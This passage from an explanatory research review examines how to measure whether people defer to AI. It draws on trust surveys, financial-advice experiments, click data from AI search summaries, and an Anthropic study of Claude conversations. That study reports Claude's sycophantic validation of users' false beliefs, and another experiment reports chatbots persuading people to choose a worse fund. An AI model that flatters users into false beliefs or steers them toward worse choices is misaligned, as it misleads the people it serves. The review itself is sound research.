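| Reuters Institute, 2026 | About 100,000 in 48 markets | Trust in news from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Gallup and Edward Jones, spring 2026 | 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over | At least some confidence in AI's expertise for managing money | About 30% |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 in 47 countries | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% |
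| Financial Conduct Authority | UK investors and potential investors aged 18 to 40 | Trust in AI tools | 56% |

These surveys differ in their questions and respondents, so the KPMG figure for early 2025 and the Reuters figure for 2026 do not show that trust more than halved. The Reuters figure is better compared with the 37% in the same survey who trusted news overall. Only 10% used a chatbot for news each week, so most of those who gave an opinion of chatbot news were probably judging something they seldom read.

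Measuring a trend requires the same pollster to ask comparable samples the same question. In *Polling Reveals That Americans Hate AI More Than ICE*, Barrientos reports that the share of Americans using AI rose from 48% to 56% in three months, although 46% viewed it negatively. The figures come from NBC News polling published in March 2026.

These findings are compatible, because someone can think AI will harm society and still find it useful for writing emails. Neither shows whether people defer to AI more than they used to.

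British evidence of a backlash needs similar care. RAi UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, concludes from a survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026 that people are becoming more cautious. A single survey can show that people say they have become more cautious, but measuring the change requires an earlier survey to compare it with. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents to the same survey said they deliberately limit their AI use, largely because of privacy and security. People who limit their use for those reasons may still accept every answer AI gives them.

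Self-reported use is also hard to interpret because people often fail to recognise AI. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and Telescope in which an estimated 99% of Americans had used at least one product with AI in it during the past week, such as a navigation app, but nearly two thirds did not realise it. Reported use can therefore rise because companies label their products more clearly. Pew Research Center avoided this problem by asking Americans how they would react if they learned afterwards that AI had been involved in work such as political speeches, news articles and songs. Their answers measure how they feel about AI doing such work, but are little evidence of whether they would rely on it for a judgment.

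### Does stated trust predict behaviour?

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared what people say about AI advice with what they do when they receive it. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes their three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people in total. Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount.

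In all three experiments, AI advice moved people's investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but when they received AI advice, it influenced them no less than it influenced others. The psychologists suggest that people may dislike a technology for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice.

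Random assignment matters here because it removes people's choice of whom to ask. Outside the laboratory, people who distrust AI can often avoid it, so their distrust may still affect their decisions. They have less choice when AI advice appears without their asking, for example at the top of search results or in software their employer has bought. Trust surveys may therefore be a reasonable guide to who will seek out AI advice but a poor guide to how much people rely on it once they see it. If more AI advice reaches people unasked, the surveys will become less informative about reliance.

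Musso and Kappes did not assess whether the recommendations in their experiments were accurate or profitable, so their results cannot show whether participants relied on them too much. Knowing that participants relied on AI advice about as much as human advice also doesn't tell us how much they relied on either, and people tend to give any advice less weight than they should. The experiments found no link with trust, but a rough measure of trust could have hidden a weak one.

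Repetition might also explain some of the result. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar experiments, in which 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and 578 people played 26. Over that many rounds, participants can learn how good an adviser is, so their general opinion of AI may stop mattering. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a mortgage has no earlier answers to judge it by.

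Other work on investment advice reports similar results. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) describes three experiments, with money at stake, in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. Merkle set out to test for aversion to AI but reports appreciation instead. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, found no difference in trust or investment between human and automated advisers, except that participants thought the human slightly more dependable. They were not investing their own money, and the paper notes that they might have favoured a human if they had been.

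In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people would follow AI advice that was clearly wrong, which none of the previous experiments shows. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The share choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less.

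In one version, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. This gave participants an obvious reason to distrust the chatbot, but its influence did not weaken. The experiment comes close to measuring deference, because anyone who compared the funds could find the right answer. However, the chatbot could present arguments, so some participants may have used their own judgment and still chosen wrongly because a misleading argument convinced them.

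The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis that separates studies in which people only evaluate advice from studies in which they must decide whether to follow it. People rated AI and human advice as equally valid when they were only evaluating it, but preferred human advice when they had to act. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, though they rated AI-generated plans just as highly. This is almost the reverse of the London result, where people preferred humans in principle but followed the AI as readily as they followed humans.

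The subject of the advice may account for some of the conflict. Musso and Kappes, Merkle, and Greubel and colleagues all studied investment, where the answer is a number or a choice of fund. For a health plan, people may want an adviser who understands them. Preferences do vary by topic. *Me vs. the machine?* asked 283 people whether they would rather have advice from an AI (0) or a human (100) on ten subjects. The overall average was 62.9. The average favored AI only for technology and software (46.1), and the preference for humans was strongest for dating and relationships. People who follow AI advice on investments may therefore not follow it as readily on personal matters.

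Stated preferences may also depend on how advice is written more than on who wrote it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of financial advice, written in the styles of an expert, an online community and an AI. The expert style came first for 47.4%, the community style for 29.1% and the AI style for 23.5%. Among participants who saw no labels, the figures were almost the same, at 47.8%, 31.5% and 20.7%.

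The preference can reverse with other texts. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people who chose between human and AI advice on moral dilemmas picked the AI's 57% of the time. Members of the public picked it 59.6% of the time, while the results for ethics experts and business students did not differ significantly from an even split. A yearly poll that showed people new samples of advice would therefore partly measure how well that year's models write. Reusing the same samples would solve that problem, but they would gradually stop resembling the advice people receive.

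### Measuring authority instead of trust

A person can trust an AI system without being ready to put its judgment above a human expert's. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) set out to measure this readiness separately from trust. They call it "algority", a person's tendency to give algorithms the kind of authority that people might otherwise give human experts.

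Their questionnaire starts with items from existing scales. Five measure trust in automation, nine measure how far people expect automated systems to perform perfectly, and six measure attitudes to authority in general. The researchers then added nine questions of their own, covering:

- whether people expect AI to be reliable in sensitive fields
- whether AI could replace experts and other human authorities
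- whether people would rely on its predictions about jobs and romantic matches
- whether they would want an AI or a human to judge a criminal case, a job interview or a loan application
- whether they would follow a navigation system's route or one that a friend suggested

The new questions are designed to distinguish people who favour human authority, people who favour AI and people who want the two to work together. This improves on asking about trust, because someone who wants a judge to use an AI's assessment alongside her own judgment and someone who wants AI to replace the judge might both say that they trust AI.

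Among the 610 people who completed the questionnaire, those who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to give AI authority. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.15 for romantic matches to 0.26 for letting AI replace experts, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.26, roughly 58% of people with above-average trust would also be above average in their willingness to let AI replace experts, compared with 42% of everyone else. Milella and Cabitza conclude that differences this small are unlikely to be noticeable in practice.

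Even the strongest of these links is uncertain. When the researchers divided people into higher-trust and lower-trust groups, the difference in attitudes to replacing experts was no longer statistically significant in the standard two-sided test. The paper's summary describes the correlations as notable "particularly in high-stakes scenarios" such as criminal justice, but trust's correlation with preferring an AI judge in a criminal case was 0.18, barely higher than the 0.16 for choosing a driving route.

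The sample could not support a national estimate because the researchers recruited computer science students at the University of Milano-Bicocca and then used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. More than 60% were under 26. The researchers collected answers from November 2022 to May 2023 and again from November 2023 to January 2024. Chatbots became far more familiar over that period, but comparing the two rounds would be risky because any difference might reflect who passed the questionnaire to whom.

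The scenarios are also hypothetical, and the researchers say that they have not fully validated the questionnaire as a scale. The most important missing test is whether people who score highly later defer more. Answers about criminal trials would be hard to verify, because few respondents will ever choose between a human judge and an AI one. The navigation question would be easier to check, since most drivers have faced that choice and a researcher could, with their permission, compare their answers with the routes they drove.

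## Changes in how people search and check answers

Browsing logs record which pages people open when they look things up online. Surveys rely on people's memory of what they did, which is less reliable. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants were wrong about whether the search page in the experiment had included an AI summary.

When people get an answer from AI, they no longer have to choose a source, and opening one becomes an optional extra step. On an ordinary search page, someone checking whether a cold remedy is safe to take with blood pressure tablets has to choose between links to, say, a health service, a pharmacy and a forum, so they know whose page they are opening before they read the answer. Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, put an AI-written summary on many results pages, usually at the top. Chatbots reply with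 an answer and sometimes a few links.

Search logs can show more clearly that people are getting answers from AI instead of websites than that they are checking answers less. Clicking an ordinary link was never much of a check, because someone who opened a pharmacy's page and believed what they read was trusting the pharmacy, unless they also compared the page with another.

### What search logs can count

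| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Summary share | Searches that show an AI summary | All searches |
| Result click rate | Searches followed by a click on an ordinary result | Searches with a summary, or searches without one |
| Cited-source click rate | Summaries from which the reader opens a cited source | All summaries shown |
| Zero-click rate | Searches with no click to an outside site | All searches |
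| Movement to chatbots | Questions people now ask a chatbot instead | Questions they would once have typed into a search engine |

The share of Google searches that show an AI summary measures exposure to AI, since Google decides when a summary appears and the reader may scroll past it. Only the rate at which people click a summary's cited sources resembles a verification rate, the share of AI outputs that people check before using them.

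Estimates of the share of searches that return an AI summary depend heavily on which searches are counted. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran more than 11,000 queries from research collections through Google in seven countries. In the United States, 42% produced a summary. Across all seven countries, the figure was 49% for questions but only 4% for searches aimed at reaching a particular website. Search Engine Journal describes three counts by marketing specialists from the same week in autumn 2026, each using a different sample. One of them, from the marketing software company Ahrefs, put the share at 83%. Comparing that figure with an older estimate based on people's everyday searches would greatly overstate the growth.

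### Clicks with and without a summary

The best-known evidence on clicks comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It uses March 2025 browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 distinct Google searches that month. The researchers reran each search in April and found that 18% produced an AI summary. They then used the next address in each person's log to work out what the person did after searching.

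People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without. A session counted as ended if the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so the figures would include someone who switched to another program to write the answer down.

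Google showed summaries for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, so pages with and without summaries answered different kinds of search. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website and will click through whether or not a summary appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same data, controlling for the length and form of each query and for differences between individuals. The gap in clicks between pages with and without summaries remained, though it narrowed as searches got longer. The paper makes no causal claim because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

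Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned people to see or not see AI summaries in Google search. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American Chrome users installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. One group saw Google as usual. For another, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

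Summaries appeared, or would have appeared if not hidden, on about 42% of searches. On those searches, hiding the summary raised clicks to outside sites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. On the other searches, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

| Outcome | Summary shown | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: visits followed by a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
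| Pew Research Center: visits that ended the session | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |

In both studies, people clicked less when a summary appeared, but click rates were much higher in the 2026 study than in the 2025 one. This difference probably comes from the methods rather than from Americans becoming keener to click. The 2026 study's extension recorded clicks directly on desktop computers, while the 2025 study counted a click only if the next page matched a link that the researchers found weeks later.

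The 1% figure for cited sources in the 2025 study is a share of visits, so it can't be compared directly with a later article by Agarwal and Sen, who report that links inside summaries drew about 8% of all clicks. Of the clicks that people in the 2025 study made from pages with a summary, roughly one in nine went to a cited source, which is similar to Agarwal and Sen's result.

### Questions that move to chatbots

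People can also skip the search page altogether. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used desktop browsing data from October 2024 to July 2025 to compare 1,008 American households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that started later. Conventional searches rose by about nine a week in the first month. By weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by about 14 a week, or 39% of the earlier level.

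Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so a later drop in their searches may have another cause, such as the end of a job hunt. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose, the opening of ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Compared with users of Google's chatbot Gemini, the 945 households that gained access used ChatGPT more afterwards, but their conventional searches did not detectably change overall.

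Searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched less to begin with. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because the same households added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks. Most of the missing searches would have had to move into ChatGPT conversations the households were already having, or disappear for some other reason.

Shi and colleagues found that users visited an outside site after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap persisted when they compared the two services within the same household. The 5.4% is a poor measure of how often users check answers, because many sessions involve no web search and give the user no source to open. The rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% during the study, while OpenAI was giving more people access to web search. The most likely reason is that more answers came with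 links, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that users became more careful.

The movement seems to have continued, going by OpenAI's own figures. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports the company's statement that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. The count includes only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web, not those it answers from its training. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*). Even an exact ratio would not show how many questions had moved from Google to ChatGPT, since people can put the same question to both or ask a chatbot things they would never have searched for.

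*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, gives the fullest account of what people use ChatGPT for. Software sorted a representative sample of messages from consumer accounts by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% of the total in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. A separate classification sorted messages by what the user wanted. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were "asking" (for information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requests to perform a task) and 11% were "expressing".

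OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and excludes accounts that organisations manage. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that asking is still the largest category outside work, but that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do something at work as elsewhere.

The share of ChatGPT messages that seek information may have stopped rising. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found a share of 20.2% in its sample and describes it as only slightly above OpenAI's global figure. The global share would then be below its mid-2025 level of 24%, unless OpenAI has changed how it classifies messages. A smaller share could still mean more questions, because ChatGPT's audience has grown a great deal since mid-2025. The share also falls when other uses grow, and messages about images and other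 media had reached 7.8% by mid-2026. The number of information-seeking questions per user would be more useful for tracking deference than the share or the total, though it would still measure only use.

### Other reasons for clicking less

Many searches are for simple facts, such as a film's release date. Taking such a fact from an AI summary hardly counts as deference, because the searcher had no opinion for the AI to replace. If summaries mainly replace website visits for these searches, clicks could fall sharply while people handled medical or legal questions as carefully as before. Researchers could test this by measuring clicks separately for questions with a one-line answer and questions on which good sources disagree. A fall in clicks for the second kind would be much better evidence of deference.

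People often left search pages without clicking before AI summaries existed, and they still do when no summary appears. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of searches led to no outside click even with the summary hidden. So about 54 of every 72 no-click searches on pages with a summary would probably have ended the same way without it, and the summary accounts for the other 18.

National zero-click rates combine searches with and without a summary. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. That rate can rise simply because more searches show a summary, even if people treat summaries the same way as before. In the experiment, people who saw Google as usual made no outside click on 72% of searches with a summary and 50% of those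 without. If those rates stayed fixed while the share of searches with a summary grew from 40% to 70%, the overall zero-click rate would rise from 59% to 65%.

Page layout explains part of the fall. Hiding the summary raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it sat at the top of the page, but made no difference when it sat lower down. Google decides the position, so the searches in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but people do tend to click whatever comes first. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a study of 30 people using an academic search engine, showed only the first four lines of each summary unless participants expanded it, which they rarely did. Their clicks on results did not fall significantly, though a study of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. An experimenter could separate the effect of layout from that of trust in AI by putting a human-written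 extract of the same length in the same place and checking whether clicks fell as much.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes matter too. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding summaries added 0.28 clicks per search among people comfortable using AI tools and 0.15 among those less comfortable. The corresponding difference between people with higher and lower trust in AI information was smaller and not statistically significant, so stated trust is again a weak guide to behaviour.

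Random assignment gave both groups similar searches, so easier questions can't explain the experimental result, but they could still distort a trend over time. If people take their hardest questions to chatbots and simple ones to Google, clicks per Google search will fall because the remaining questions are easier. Measuring clicks for the same set of search types each year would remove most of this problem.

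### Whether a click is a check

The cited-source click rate misses people who check in other ways. Several respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they ran a separate Google search. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking a chatbot, found that pages the chatbot had not cited were the most common place to check. Eighty-two participants opened such pages on all six questions, and 63 opened them on none. Counting only cited links would have classed some of the most persistent checkers as never checking.

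People may also click for reasons other than doubt. Li and Aral showed search results to 4,927 Americans. Those with greater trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. Adding reference links made people trust an AI answer more, and invalid links increased trust as much as valid ones. Clicks on sources could therefore rise along with trust, although a verification rate should fall as trust rises.

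A low click rate does not prove that people failed to judge the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on about 12% of references in ChatGPT, the highest rate for any of the chatbots, and were mostly satisfied with the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that plausibility mattered more to the students than checking. But some questions were on familiar topics, such as why leaves change colour, so the students may have known enough to judge those answers without opening the references.

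Comparing how people respond to right and wrong answers measures deference more directly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding. Those who saw plain answers showed no significant difference in how much they checked right and wrong ones, and they accepted about half of the wrong answers. They accepted far more of the right answers, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

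Another group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw plain answers, and they also searched the web less. Yet they accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate, 52%. This may be because they checked more selectively, searching the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The questions were also hard enough that checking may not have helped much. A fall in clicks therefore does not by itself show that people are accepting more errors.

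These checking rates are many times higher than the 1% in everyday browsing. The experiment put links and a search box beside each question, and participants knew they had to choose an answer, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary searches. A search company could run a more realistic study by having experts grade a random sample of its summaries. It could then compare what readers did after right and wrong summaries on similar questions. More searching after wrong summaries would suggest that readers notice some errors. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because readers often can't tell that an answer is wrong until they check it. The company would also need to ask some readers what they finally believed. To detect a trend, it would have to repeat the study with errors that are similarly hard to notice.

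### Who holds the data

Google and OpenAI hold the records that such a test needs, and each has a commercial interest in what it releases. Google has said that AI Overviews send websites higher-quality visits, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed on a site or how quickly they left. OpenAI benefits from looking like a serious rival to Google, so there is reason to be cautious about its one-fifth figure. Its usage statistics are more detailed, but OpenAI chooses the categories and outsiders cannot check them against the messages.

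Publishers lose advertising and subscriptions when readers stop clicking, so they have reason to stress the losses and blame AI. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google launched its AI summaries about two years into that period, so they cannot explain the whole fall. A test by The Washington Post provides better evidence than traffic totals. Before launching an AI search feature, the newspaper showed AI answers above the ordinary results to some website visitors but not others. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses the records of 37,561 of those visitors. The results apply to people searching one newspaper's own articles, and the newspaper supplied the data.

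Marketing companies sell advice on how to appear in AI answers, so they benefit when the change in how people search looks large and urgent. They publish frequent, recent counts, but these mostly record what search engines display. The Ahrefs report on searches for brand names, for example, gives no click figures.

Independent researchers can recruit volunteers who let them record their browsing, as Agarwal and Sen did, or use a commercial panel. Shi and colleagues used Comscore's panel, which covered roughly 170,000 to 240,000 active American households a month, but only on desktop computers and without the text of their questions to ChatGPT. *SearchLog* (Spina and Trippas, 2026) offers a free browser extension for laboratory studies that records the AI summaries people see, what they click, how long they stay and what they search for next. If researchers used it with summaries of known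 accuracy, they could capture the separate searches that are missed by counting only clicks on cited sources.

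## Signs of deference in chatbot conversations

Chat transcripts, unlike search logs, record how users reply to the answers they get. For example, a user who asks a chatbot how to respond to a hurtful message from a sister might rewrite its draft, dispute its reading of the quarrel, or type "perfect, sending it now". Researchers treat it as a sign of deference when a user asks the AI what to do, accepts its script word for word, or says that the AI knows better.

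Transcripts show that a user accepted a chatbot's answer more clearly than they show that the user didn't check it. A user who replied "perfect" to a draft may have shown it to a friend first, or may never have sent it.

### How researchers classify conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

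To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on users' autonomy, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each on seven scales as none, mild, moderate or severe, and described the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could read summaries of common patterns.

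Three of the scales measure "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers rate potential because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values or what they did next. The other four scales cover conditions that might make such harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

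### What the scales count

Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, usually for good reason, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. The researchers consider deference disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that go against the person's values.

People can also become disempowered without deferring. The scale for false beliefs, "reality distortion potential", mainly rates the AI's behaviour, from giving accurate information to confirming delusions. This distortion most often happened through sycophantic validation, in which the AI agrees with what the user already thinks. If a user suspects a neighbour of spying and Claude agrees, the user has not replaced their own judgment with Claude's. The rate could therefore fall because Anthropic trained a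 less flattering model, even if users were just as willing to defer.

The other two scales in this group are closer to deference. "Value judgment distortion potential" rises as users hand over moral judgments to the AI. In a mild case, a user asks once whether it was rude to stop replying to a date and gets a firm verdict. In a moderate case, a user asks repeatedly, over eight messages, whether they behaved selfishly about a sister's wedding. In severe cases, users treat the AI's values as outranking their own, for example by trusting its judgment over theirs on divorce, parenting and politics. Cases where Claude agrees with a moral judgment the user has already made don't count.

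"Action distortion potential" rises as users hand over decisions and actions that involve their values. Asking whether to send an email now or tomorrow is rated mild. The moderate level typically requires at least three requests for instructions in one conversation, and the severe level covers people who outsource decisions across many parts of life. Because the measure is restricted to values, it misses a lot of deference. A student who submits a science essay written by Claude is rated "none", as is a programmer who accepts all of Claude's code without reading it. Submitting an essay written by Claude for an ethics class is rated mild. Low rates in technical work are therefore partly a result of the definition and are weak evidence of whether people check that work.

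Authority projection, one of the four accompanying conditions, requires the user to say that the AI's judgment is better than their own, as in "you know better than me". Under the rating instructions, someone who asks for help with 20 decisions but never makes such a statement does not qualify. The scale therefore misses people who defer to the AI without saying so.

### How common the signs are

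In its own summary of the study, Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

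The study's best-known figure is that 0.076% of conversations had severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe kinds. Handing over actions was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. Across both levels, about 0.9% of conversations involved handing over actions and 0.5% involved handing over value judgments. These combined rates are more useful for tracking deference than the severe rates because people can defer a great deal without serious disruption to their lives.

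For authority projection, the moderate level is rarer than the severe one, which is odd. The classifier may be reacting to words such as "master", which its instructions list as a sign of severity. In the second most common pattern among 539 conversations rated moderate or severe on this scale, users made Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers wanted to measure. Others involved role-play, or code containing the comment "Problem solved, my master". A rise in role-play could change this measure more than a change in deference would.

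Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three main scales. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, the topic of about 40% of all conversations.

In conversations rated moderate or severe for values or actions, users usually asked outright for verdicts or instructions, and few pushed back. Some asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and for advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as obliging.

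Evidence that users acted on the advice is much rarer. The classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues treat these as lower bounds, since many people never return to tell a chatbot how things went. The figure for actions depends heavily on expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who sent Claude's message without reading it and was pleased with the result would have deferred just as much but would not be counted.

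### How accurate the ratings are

To test the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can still matter, because rating a mild conversation as moderate moves it across the line that the study uses for most of its comparisons. With only one human rater, the test cannot show how often two people would agree.

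Estimates of rare behaviour are especially sensitive to false alarms. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If the whole process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms, roughly two thirds of that total. A sample of 50 conversations, which the researchers chose to include many severe cases, can't rule out an error rate that low.

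In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter made the opposite mistake, discarding about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any scale. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement. Such errors matter less for measuring a trend than for measuring a level, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes every month can still detect a change.

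### Whether the signs are increasing

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, taking nearly 43,000 from each full month. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share with signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

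People who rate conversations differ from typical users. The first filter kept about 22% of rated conversations in its test but 7% of the December sample, so material relevant to the study was roughly three times as common in rated conversations. That difference alone would not create a rise, but the rated sample also changed from month to month, which could.

For example, software development made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, while topics with higher rates of disempowerment potential made up a growing share. This shift would raise the average by itself. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked separately at the six topics with the highest rates and found increases within them too, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole rise. However, the people rating conversations *within* a topic may also have changed. Those who rated a chat about their relationship in late 2025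 may have been in deeper trouble than those who did so a year earlier.

Of the four accompanying conditions, signs of vulnerability increased the most. The researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable (which they think unlikely), users had become more willing to disclose their problems, or more vulnerable people had started giving ratings.

Better models may also have changed who gives feedback. If Claude fails less often at basic tasks, fewer people will click thumbs down to complain, and personal conversations will make up more of the conversations that still get rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings did rise, from 75.7% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later. If only complaints about failures had disappeared, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential would have risen by about a tenth, for example from 5.0% to 5.5%. A larger increase would need another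 cause, such as people no longer bothering to give working code a thumbs up.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so the researchers doubt that the releases explain all of it. They also suggest that people may have become more comfortable seeking advice as they got used to Claude, which is the explanation closest to growing deference. If conversations grew longer, that could also have contributed, because the higher levels depend partly on repeated requests and longer conversations give users more chances to make them. However, the classifier is also instructed to consider how frequent the requests are.

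The study therefore shows that deference rose in rated conversations, but not that users in general deferred more. Anthropic could avoid much of this uncertainty by classifying a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping only the scores.

### Why approval ratings matter

On all three main scales, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than the 79.8% average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral judgments, which they often regretted. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs continued to approve.

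A company that relies on satisfaction scores could therefore miss excessive deference or even mistake it for success. Developers also train models partly on human preferences, which could reward a model for taking over decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 synthetic conversations that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each and selected among them using a preference model, which predicts the replies people would favour. Selecting more strongly for preferred replies did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The test gives little reason to think that training on human preferences strongly encourages disempowering replies, though it may fail to discourage them.

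High approval can also mean that deferring was sensible. In one of the invented conversations, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both replies advise holding firm, but one gives direct orders and the other adds that the parent knows the child best. The grader classified the one with direct orders as supporting disempowerment, though a parent dealing with a tantrum might reasonably prefer it.

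### Evidence from other chatbots

Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions so that others could apply them to other companies' chatbots, where they expect the rates to differ. One suitable public dataset is WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classifies 100,000 of these transcripts for failures. But WildChat's users knew that others would see their conversations. In a later, larger version, about 95% of users contributed only one conversation, which would make it hard to track how people change.

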